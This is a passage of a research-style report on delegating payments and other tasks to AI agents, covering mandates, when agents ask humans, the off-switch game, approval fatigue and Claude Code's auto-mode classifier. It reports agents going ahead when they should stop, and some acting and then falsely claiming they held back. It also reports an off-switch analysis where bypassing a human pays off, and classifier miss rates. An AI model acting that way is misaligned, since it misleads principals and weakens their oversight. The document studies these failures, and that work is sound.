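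The FIDO Alliance has two groups working on agents. One, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how users delegate actions to agents. The other, chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for payments, starting from Google's protocol and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says the protocol and the design complement each other, with Google's protocol defining and communicating the user's consent and Verifiable Intent turning that consent into evidence that others can verify.

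It is hard to tell how much anyone uses the payments protocol. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a company guide, mentions 60 organisations that supported it at launch, but they may not be using it for live purchases. The official sample programs simulate the payment companies, and the documentation describes fully delegated shopping as something expected "in the near future".

Published figures are often for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for finding products and placing orders. Google says UCP supports direct checkout for hundreds of thousands of brands and retailers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) puts adoption at 26 sites. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither measures use of the payments protocol.

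NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols and research into the security and identity of agents. Such standards could make delegation tokens easier to recognise, but they are generally voluntary, so a shop could still refuse the tokens. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to become standard, because there will probably be several. A householder's agent may therefore need different credentials for her bank and her supermarket.

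### When the platform refuses

A platform may object to an agent on its site even if it accepts that a customer has authorised it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and order goods for her. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

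Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. It also said that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. Perplexity defended its users' right to choose their own AI. It said Amazon sued because agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity is right that Amazon loses advertising when software does the shopping, but any shop also has good reasons to want to know which of its visitors are software.

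The courts disagreed about whose permission mattered. In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation whether or not customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. It held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, so Perplexity had probably not broken the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the same court left that decision in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

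The ruling favours customers who want to use agents, but it does not give those agents a right to use Amazon's site. The judges considered whether Perplexity had probably broken computer access laws, not whether Amazon must allow agents. They limited the decision to the facts of the case and set no broader principles about agents or other kinds of liability, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. Amazon might still block agents technically or rely on its terms of service.

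The court's reasoning may also fit a digital fiduciary less well than it fits Comet. The court noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The bills agent may act while the householder is asleep, on a mandate she signed weeks earlier. A court could treat the mandate as her direction, or decide that the agent's provider, rather than the householder, was accessing the site.

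Better credentials would not end this kind of dispute. A delegation token would show Amazon that a customer had authorised the assistant and which company operated it, so Amazon could admit the assistant for some purposes and not others. But Amazon could also use the token to block every such agent with a single rule. Platforms that want to keep agents out will find it easier to exclude an agent that identifies itself honestly than one that passes for a person using Chrome.

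## Deciding when to ask a human

A bank can verify that the householder authorised her agent to pay the water company, but not whether she would want it to pay a particular bill. Suppose the company usually charges her €38 a month but sends an invoice for €280 in January. Her mandate permits the payment. The company may have misread her meter, or the invoice may be a genuine yearly adjustment. The agent can pay it, leave it unpaid or ask her.

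Kolt asks when, and how often, an agent should seek its user's consent. The householder would be doing much of the work she had delegated if the agent asked about every bill, but if it never asked, she would bear the consequences of every mistake it made within her limits.

### A rule or a doubt

Sometimes an agent must ask because a confirmation rule requires it, as with the householder's supplier changes. The enforcement point applies that rule however good the new tariff looks.

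An agent may also ask because it is unsure about an action that the mandate permits. The €280 invoice passes every test at the enforcement point, so the householder will hear about it before payment only if the agent decides to ask. An attacker who controls the agent can suppress these questions, but not those that a confirmation rule requires.

When she confirms a change of supplier, she gives the agent authority it lacked, whereas her answer to a question about the water bill gives information to an agent that already has the authority.

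If the agent sends its questions through a tool, the mandate must also grant access to that tool, or the enforcement point will block the questions.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking, including the householder's time. If she catches every wrong payment and never blocks a right one, asking avoids an expected loss of p·L. The agent should therefore ask when p·L > c, or

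p > c/L

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L.

The figures for the water bill are invented. If answering takes €2 worth of the householder's time and a wrong payment would cost her the full €280, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 2/280, or about 0.7%. It should therefore ask even if it is 99% sure that the invoice is correct, because that leaves a 1% chance of error.

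Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches a share r of wrong payments and blocks a share f of correct ones, and each correct payment is worth G to her. The table shows the value of each choice.

| Choice | If the payment is wrong (chance p) | If the payment is right (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | −L | G |
| Ask first | −(1 − r)·L − c | (1 − f)·G − c |
| Leave it unpaid | 0 | 0 |

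Weighting each outcome by its chance and comparing the first two rows, the agent should ask rather than pay when

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

The left side is the loss her review is expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of asking plus the value of the good payments she is expected to block.

Suppose she catches 60% of wrong payments (r = 0.6), blocks 5% of right ones (f = 0.05), and avoids a €15 late fee by paying on time (G = €15). The condition becomes 168p > 2 + 0.75(1 − p), so the threshold rises from 0.7% to 1.6%. Designers would have to measure r and f, and both may get worse if she tires of approving requests.

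The size of the loss matters much more in this example. If the water company refunds overpayments, a wrong payment might cost her only €20 in time and trouble. The threshold would then be 10% with a perfect reviewer and about 22% with the fallible one. An agent should therefore find out whether it can undo a payment before deciding whether to ask about it.

With the original figures, p must also be below 9.7% for asking to be better than leaving the invoice unpaid. Above that, asking for her approval is too risky because she would approve 40% of wrong payments. The agent should instead hold the payment, tell her it has done so and query the invoice.

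### When the agent misjudges the risk

Suppose 5% of invoices like this one are wrong, but the agent puts the chance at 1%. It calculates that asking would cost her about €1.06 more than it saved, so it pays the invoice without asking. Asking would actually have saved her an average of €5.69 net per invoice. If the agent instead estimated 3% when the true figure was 0.5%, it would ask, at an average net cost to her of €1.91 per invoice.

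DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises expected costs, and that a larger bias raises them more. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar result for a small model that can pass a task to a stronger one. He proves a limit on the extra cost of bad handovers that depends on how far the small model's confidence differs from its true chance of success. He concludes that improving the model's confidence estimates matters more than refining the decision rule.

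This is a serious problem for the household agent because its threshold is so low. It has to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and a few months of one household's bills are too little data to test whether it does so reliably. A provider could pool records from many customers, but the records would need to show which payments were wrong.

Shaikh also shows why an agent should not always ask at the first sign of doubt. Another step of work may resolve the doubt with less trouble than a question. The household agent could look up last January's invoice. If it included the same yearly adjustment, the chance of an error might fall below the threshold, and the agent would not need to ask the householder.

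In a first test with two coding models, handing over partway through an answer gave better results than checking finished answers, at the same cost. The test used a fixed threshold, so it did not try the full method for deciding whether to wait for more evidence. The reviewer was also a stronger model rather than a person, who would be slower and more expensive to interrupt.

### The reject option and learning to defer

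The rule p > c/L is much older than language models. In 1970, Chow studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and how often it declines to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the resulting "reject option". If declining carries a fixed penalty c and a mistake carries a penalty of 1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

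The person who takes over may be good at some cases and bad at others, which a fixed penalty for asking doesn't reflect. In the method called learning to defer, the system also estimates how likely that person is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show that when all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the system should hand over a case if the person is at least as likely as the system to be right.

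The householder knows whether she asked a plumber to come, but she probably doesn't know whether a standing charge is correct for her tariff. So her r would be high for an unexpected plumber's bill and low for a billing formula. An agent that used the same r for both would ask her too often about billing formulas and not often enough about plumbers' bills.

Mozannar and Sontag train the system jointly to make predictions and to decide when to defer to an expert, so it can specialise in cases the expert finds hard. Their method needs cases with both the correct answers and the expert's decisions. A hospital might have thousands of these, but a householder who answers two questions a month would take years to produce enough.

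### Why an agent would let itself be stopped

An agent that could act alone needs a reason to let a human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain what would do so.

For example, the internet company offers the householder a year's service for €240 if she pays in advance, instead of €25 a month. She would save €60 if she stays in her flat all year. If she moves out after eight months, paying monthly would cost only €200, so prepaying would cost her €40 more. The mandate permits the payment, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to stay or move.

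Paying without asking is worth an average of €10, and declining the offer is worth nothing. If the agent asks and she answers correctly, she gets the €60 saving when she is staying and avoids the loss when she is moving, for an average of €30. Asking is therefore worth €20 more than the agent's best choice alone, before subtracting anything for the burden of answering.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this advantage as

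Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the chance that she lets the action go ahead, and E is the average over the agent's uncertainty. Δ, the agent's gain from waiting for her decision, is provably never negative if she always chooses what is best for her, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad. The agent gains because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

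### When the reason to defer disappears

The argument assumes that the agent is uncertain. If it is 95% sure that the householder will stay, paying in advance is worth €55 on average. Asking is then better only if she gives the wrong answer less than about 3.4% of the time, compared with 40% when the agent thought the chances were even. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and expects to lose if she might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

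Uncertainty is not enough if the human often chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, they show that

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the agent's belief about U, π′ measures how much more likely she is to approve as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the agent's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the agent is uncertain and her choices follow her interests closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error. Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then couldn't choose anything useful to propose.

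Questions are also free in the game. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier work showed the game's main results depend on this. In the internet example, if a question costs €2 and the agent is 95% sure she will stay, asking breaks even only if she never makes a mistake.

Their own paper drops the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

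| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| New version | −1, nothing is deleted | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the human should approve only when she has the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. An agent can therefore have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. But if it told her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations of code and system, and the average would be 2.

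Finally, the game assumes that the agent's only goal is to benefit the human. A provider that earned a commission on advance payments might build an agent with other goals. Language models are also not built to calculate Δ, so the theory explains why deferring can make sense but doesn't predict that they will defer. A confirmation rule avoids both problems because it applies regardless of the agent's estimates or goals.

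### Tests of when agents ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%.

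A threshold of 53% would make sense if a mistake cost about twice as much as a question. In the invented water bill example, a mistake costs 140 times as much. The models also misjudged their own accuracy when the researchers did not supply it, and were overconfident in 66% of combinations of model and case type.

Telling a model how bad a mistake would be can help it decide when to escalate. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice by that measure 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. They also trained a small Qwen model to calculate the better choice explicitly. It was almost always right when the prompt stated its accuracy, but only about 84% of the time otherwise, because it made up a figure. A model can easily learn the arithmetic, but it still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy.

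Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured missed and needless questions in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each, removed three to five essential details or made them unclear. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop had to be. Agents could question a simulated human, which was another language model that supplied a detail only when asked about it. In the table, "missed" is the share of gaps the agent never resolved by asking, and "needless" is the share of its questions that did not concern any gap.

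| Model | Database tasks: missed | Database tasks: needless | Programming tasks: missed | Programming tasks: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

Every model missed over a third of the information gaps in the database tasks and over 60% in the programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. The figures for needless questions may be somewhat too high, since a sensible but vague question could count as irrelevant.

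Asking all the questions at the start would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task but not explore the database, compared with 61% when it could explore. The model also sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, which accounted for 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as its alignment failures.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests a wider range of reasons to stop, including broken tools and conflicting evidence. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ by a single change, so that the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask on the other. This exposes agents that always act as well as those that always refuse. Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% when the agent should act and 59.1% when it should stop. The 19.4% failure rate on tasks the agent should complete includes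 failed attempts, so it does not measure how often agents asked needless questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall results, getting both tasks right in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. Gemini was better at acting (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude at stopping (79.0% against 65.4%). A provider choosing between them would need to know whether failing to act or failing to stop harms its customers more.

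In about 18% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In about 20% it went ahead, and in nearly 3% it acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were no better at stopping before actions that changed something than before tasks that only produced a report.

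Newer models are not always better at deciding when to ask. Liu and colleagues found that recent Claude and Gemini models had become better at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting but worse at stopping. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of chat assistants, the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%, but the latest models scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. A hasty answer in a chat is usually easier to correct than a hasty payment.

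On this evidence, a principal should require the agent to get confirmation before taking actions with serious or hard-to-undo consequences. The agent's own questions are an additional safeguard, but she should not rely on them to catch serious mistakes.

### What the request should contain

The file-deletion example shows why a request needs more than "Shall I go ahead?" The householder can correct the agent only if she learns what it knows. For the water bill, a useful request would include:

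- **The exact action:** pay €280 to the water company's listed account on 20 January.
- **The reason for asking:** the last six invoices were €38 each, and this one does not include a meter reading.
- **What the agent has checked:** there was no yearly adjustment last January.
- **Her choices:** pay it all, pay the usual €38 and query the rest, or hold the payment.
- **The deadline and default:** what the agent will do if she has not answered by 6 p.m. on 20 January.

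Ordinary software should copy the amount and account from the proposed call into the approval request, so that a misled agent cannot describe one payment and make another. It should also attach the invoice, because the agent's summary may leave out a detail that would change her mind. Her approval should cover only the payment she saw. If the company sends a corrected invoice for €290, the agent has to ask again.

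An agent should ask a human before the first step it cannot undo. If it is replacing a client's home insurance, it should have the new policy in place and ask the client before it cancels the old one. If it cancels first and asks only when it fails to buy the new policy, the client can no longer choose to keep the old one.

### Who should receive it

The person who answers must have the authority to decide, and should know enough to decide well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the person or institution that delegates authority from an operator who may approve actions on their behalf. A daughter who sets up an agent for her father can approve his payments only if he has authorised her to. An office manager may have the authority to approve a flight but need to ask the traveller whether the times work.

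The mandate should name a deputy for when the principal is away and specify which decisions the deputy can make. The agent should use contact details from the mandate or another trusted record. If it took them from an invoice, a fraudster could approve their own bill.

### When nobody answers

Under a confirmation rule, silence has to count as refusal, so an unanswered request should expire and the enforcement point should cancel the call. If silence counted as consent, a "confirm" rule would work like an "auto" rule whenever the householder was on holiday.

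When the agent asks because of its own doubt, it already has authority to pay, so it has to choose what to do by default if she doesn't answer. It can usually wait until the due date at no cost. After that, with the invented figures, paying is better than leaving the invoice unpaid if (1 − p)·15 > p·280, or p is below about 5.1%. Together with the earlier thresholds, this gives a complete policy for the €280 invoice, assuming she normally answers.

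| Agent's estimate that the invoice is wrong | What it should do | If she has not answered by the due date |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | Pay | No question to answer |
| 1.6% to 5.1% | Ask | Pay |
| 5.1% to 9.7% | Ask | Leave it unpaid |
| Above 9.7% | Leave it unpaid, tell her and query it | It stays unpaid |

An agent with poor estimates cannot apply these bands reliably, so a simpler rule may be safer. The householder could tell the agent in advance to hold any unusual bill unless the company is threatening to cut her off.

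A reversible step is often better than paying or refusing. The agent could pay the usual €38 and dispute the rest, or schedule the full payment for the due date so that she can still cancel it. A travel agent might reserve a seat that the airline will hold for 24 hours. The mandate must permit the temporary step too, and the agent needs to check when it stops being reversible, because a free hold that becomes a purchase at midnight only postpones the decision until then.

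Cancelling can also do harm. If the householder misses a request to approve the renewal of her home insurance and the agent does nothing, she is left uninsured. She could avoid this by authorising the agent in advance to renew the existing policy up to a stated price, while still requiring her approval for a new insurer.

The *Mandato* record has no field for a deadline or a default, so a designer would have to add them or keep them in a separate policy. The householder should approve them when she signs, because an agent that could set its own deadlines could be misled into asking at 3 a.m., waiting ten minutes and then paying.

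## How well human approval works

An approval protects the principal only if the person giving it would have stopped a bad request. Suppose the office manager's firm now runs several agents, which together send her 200 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, approvals take 100 minutes. In 30 seconds she can open an invoice and compare it with the last one from the same supplier. If she cuts her review to five seconds, she finishes in about 17 minutes but has time to read only the payee and the amount. She would probably still notice a bill for €28,000 instead of €280, but she would miss an invoice that the firm had already paid, because she would have to open another document to check.

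Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook signs that it is wrong. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little about automation bias, which can affect someone answering their first request.

### Records from Claude Code

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic's measurements of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it makes the product and also offers an automatic checker that replaces many of the approval requests.

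Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users bypass permission checks from the start.

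Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using interactive sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

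Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says these users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not show how many interruptions prevented harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how carefully they monitor.

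Outside Claude Code, the company sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Claude classified 73% of them as having some human involvement, but it tended to classify calls this way even when no human was involved. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### What independent studies found

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which suggests that reviewers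 were not simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing trust, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less. These reviewers also approved a much smaller share than the 97% of permission requests accepted in Claude Code. They could inspect finished work, whereas a permission request may show only a command.

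Someone who reviews code carefully may still approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap too small to show a real difference. But developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files.

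Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Neither survey had a representative sample, and people may overstate how careful they are.

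### Experiments with bad requests

An experiment can measure how often people miss bad requests, because the researchers know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

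Fatigue explains only part of this result. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they let most of them through even at the start. They had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that the environment was safe. People protecting their own money might do better.

In an experiment by Yan, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first set standing rules, most of which told the assistant to ask. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Participants had personally approved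 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules. The rules did not reliably reduce the total time spent once the time to write them was included.

From those counts, people with standing rules stopped roughly 40% of the unwanted actions, and people who approved each action stopped about 60%. Both rates are much higher than the 13.6% in the coding study. Yan's study used everyday actions, such as sending a message or spending money, and more than a third of them were bad. Real requests are mostly harmless, which makes it harder to stay alert.

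Catch rates like these can determine whether an agent should ask for approval. In the example of the €280 water bill, the householder caught 60% of wrong payments, and asking her was the best choice when the chance of error was between 1.6% and 9.7%. If she caught only 13.6% and nothing else changed, asking would never be the best choice. The agent would do better to pay when the chance of error was below about 5.1% and hold the payment otherwise. For asking to be worthwhile, answering would have to cost her less than about €1.20 of her time.

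### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft, moves much of the user's review to the start of the task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The agent drafts a plan as a list of plain-language steps. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, then accepts the plan. She can take over the agent's browser at any time, for example to choose another seat. Before high-stakes steps such as the booking, a mechanism called an action guard asks for her approval.

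A misunderstanding is much easier to correct at the planning stage than after the agent has worked for an hour. The user can also add something the agent doesn't know, such as which website sells the right laptop charger. Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they engage with them, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach and not because they have noticed a danger. A plan also cannot cover what the agent discovers later. If the shuttle is full, the agent cannot tell from the employee's approval of the plan whether she would accept a taxi.

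Mozannar and colleagues present the benefits of joint planning as hypotheses. They set the agent to interrupt only when necessary and chose the wording of that rule through informal use, because they had no data on when an interruption was right. They suggest tuning the rule with simulated users, which they also used, among other methods, to test the system. Tests with simulated users can measure whether timely help lets an agent finish more tasks, but not whether a tired employee would notice the wrong date on her fifteenth booking, so they provide little evidence about how well action guards work as a safeguard.

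### Fewer and clearer requests

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. The researchers recommend making it clear whether an action can be undone and whether it fits what the user asked for. They also want users to be able to accept or refuse a single action separately from the overall approach.

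An agent can also learn from past decisions when to stop asking for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that stopped checking low-risk plans with a simulated user who had approved 95% of requests, but still checked before changing security-sensitive files. However, a person might also approve 95% of requests because they are fatigued. The agent would then mistake inattention for a preference and ask even less. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of stable wishes.

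### Letting a machine look first

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model classifier screens actions in the user's place. Fixed rules let through harmless actions such as reading files, along with edits inside the project folder, and the classifier judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, which could sway it towards approval. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first blocked.

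| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

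After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. The system brings in a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A firm could instead send every block to a person. If two of the office manager's 200 daily requests were bad, she would review two or three cases a day at these error rates, and on average fewer than one would be a false alarm. She could spend ten minutes on each case. The classifier would miss a bad request about once every three days. Its error rates come from coding, though, and might be worse for invoices.

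The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It does worse when the limits of the user's permission are unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases in which auto mode let most of the risky actions through. Many of these were file edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode is now the default in interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

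Where the householder's mandate requires her confirmation, screening cannot replace it. A classifier can flag a suspicious electricity contract before she reads it, but she still has to decide whether to agree to it.

### When oversight changes nothing

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems appear acceptable and shifting responsibility to the person supervising them. The office manager who approves payments in five seconds is in a similar position. If a payment goes wrong, the provider can cite her approval, even though her review changed nothing.

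Green wanted institutions to be responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case. The experiments above support his demand for evidence, since human reviewers' catch rates varied so much between settings.

Anthropic also opposes rules requiring humans to approve every action, but its conclusion differs from Green's. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That standard needs testing too, because, as Zhu and Cai warn, a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control.

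A firm can supervise its approvers as well as its agents. Someone other than the office manager could track how long she spends on requests and occasionally send her a fake one that she should reject, with the payment disabled. If she caught only three out of 20, the firm would know that her approval offered little protection. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long unbroken runs of approvals. Auditing completed payments is a separate check for errors that approvers missed.

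### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays household bills would normally fall outside this category. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

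- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations using a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

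These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

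Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider might try to comply with a stop button and a training course on automation bias, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect that awareness alone makes people more careful. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, regulators have grounds to ask for more, including tests with the people who will do the reviewing.

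## Checking the agent's work over time

Enforcement and approval check actions one at a time, before they happen. Many of a long-running agent's faults show up only when someone compares a month of its work with what the principal wanted. Suppose one of the office manager's agents handles supplier invoices and takes 50 actions a day. Even if it rarely makes mistakes, it has far more chances to make one than an agent that books a single flight. Over the months, her instructions may also drop out of the text the model reads, and prices, suppliers and staff will change while the mandate stays the same.

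### How small errors add up

If each action has a probability p of breaching the mandate, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one breach in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 50 actions a day, the agent takes 1,500 actions in 30 days. If each action has a 0.1% chance of breaching the mandate, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. Reducing that to 5% would require a breach rate of about one in 29,000 actions. The householder's bills agent might take ten actions a month. At the same 0.1% rate, it would have a 1% chance of a breach in any month and 11% over a year.

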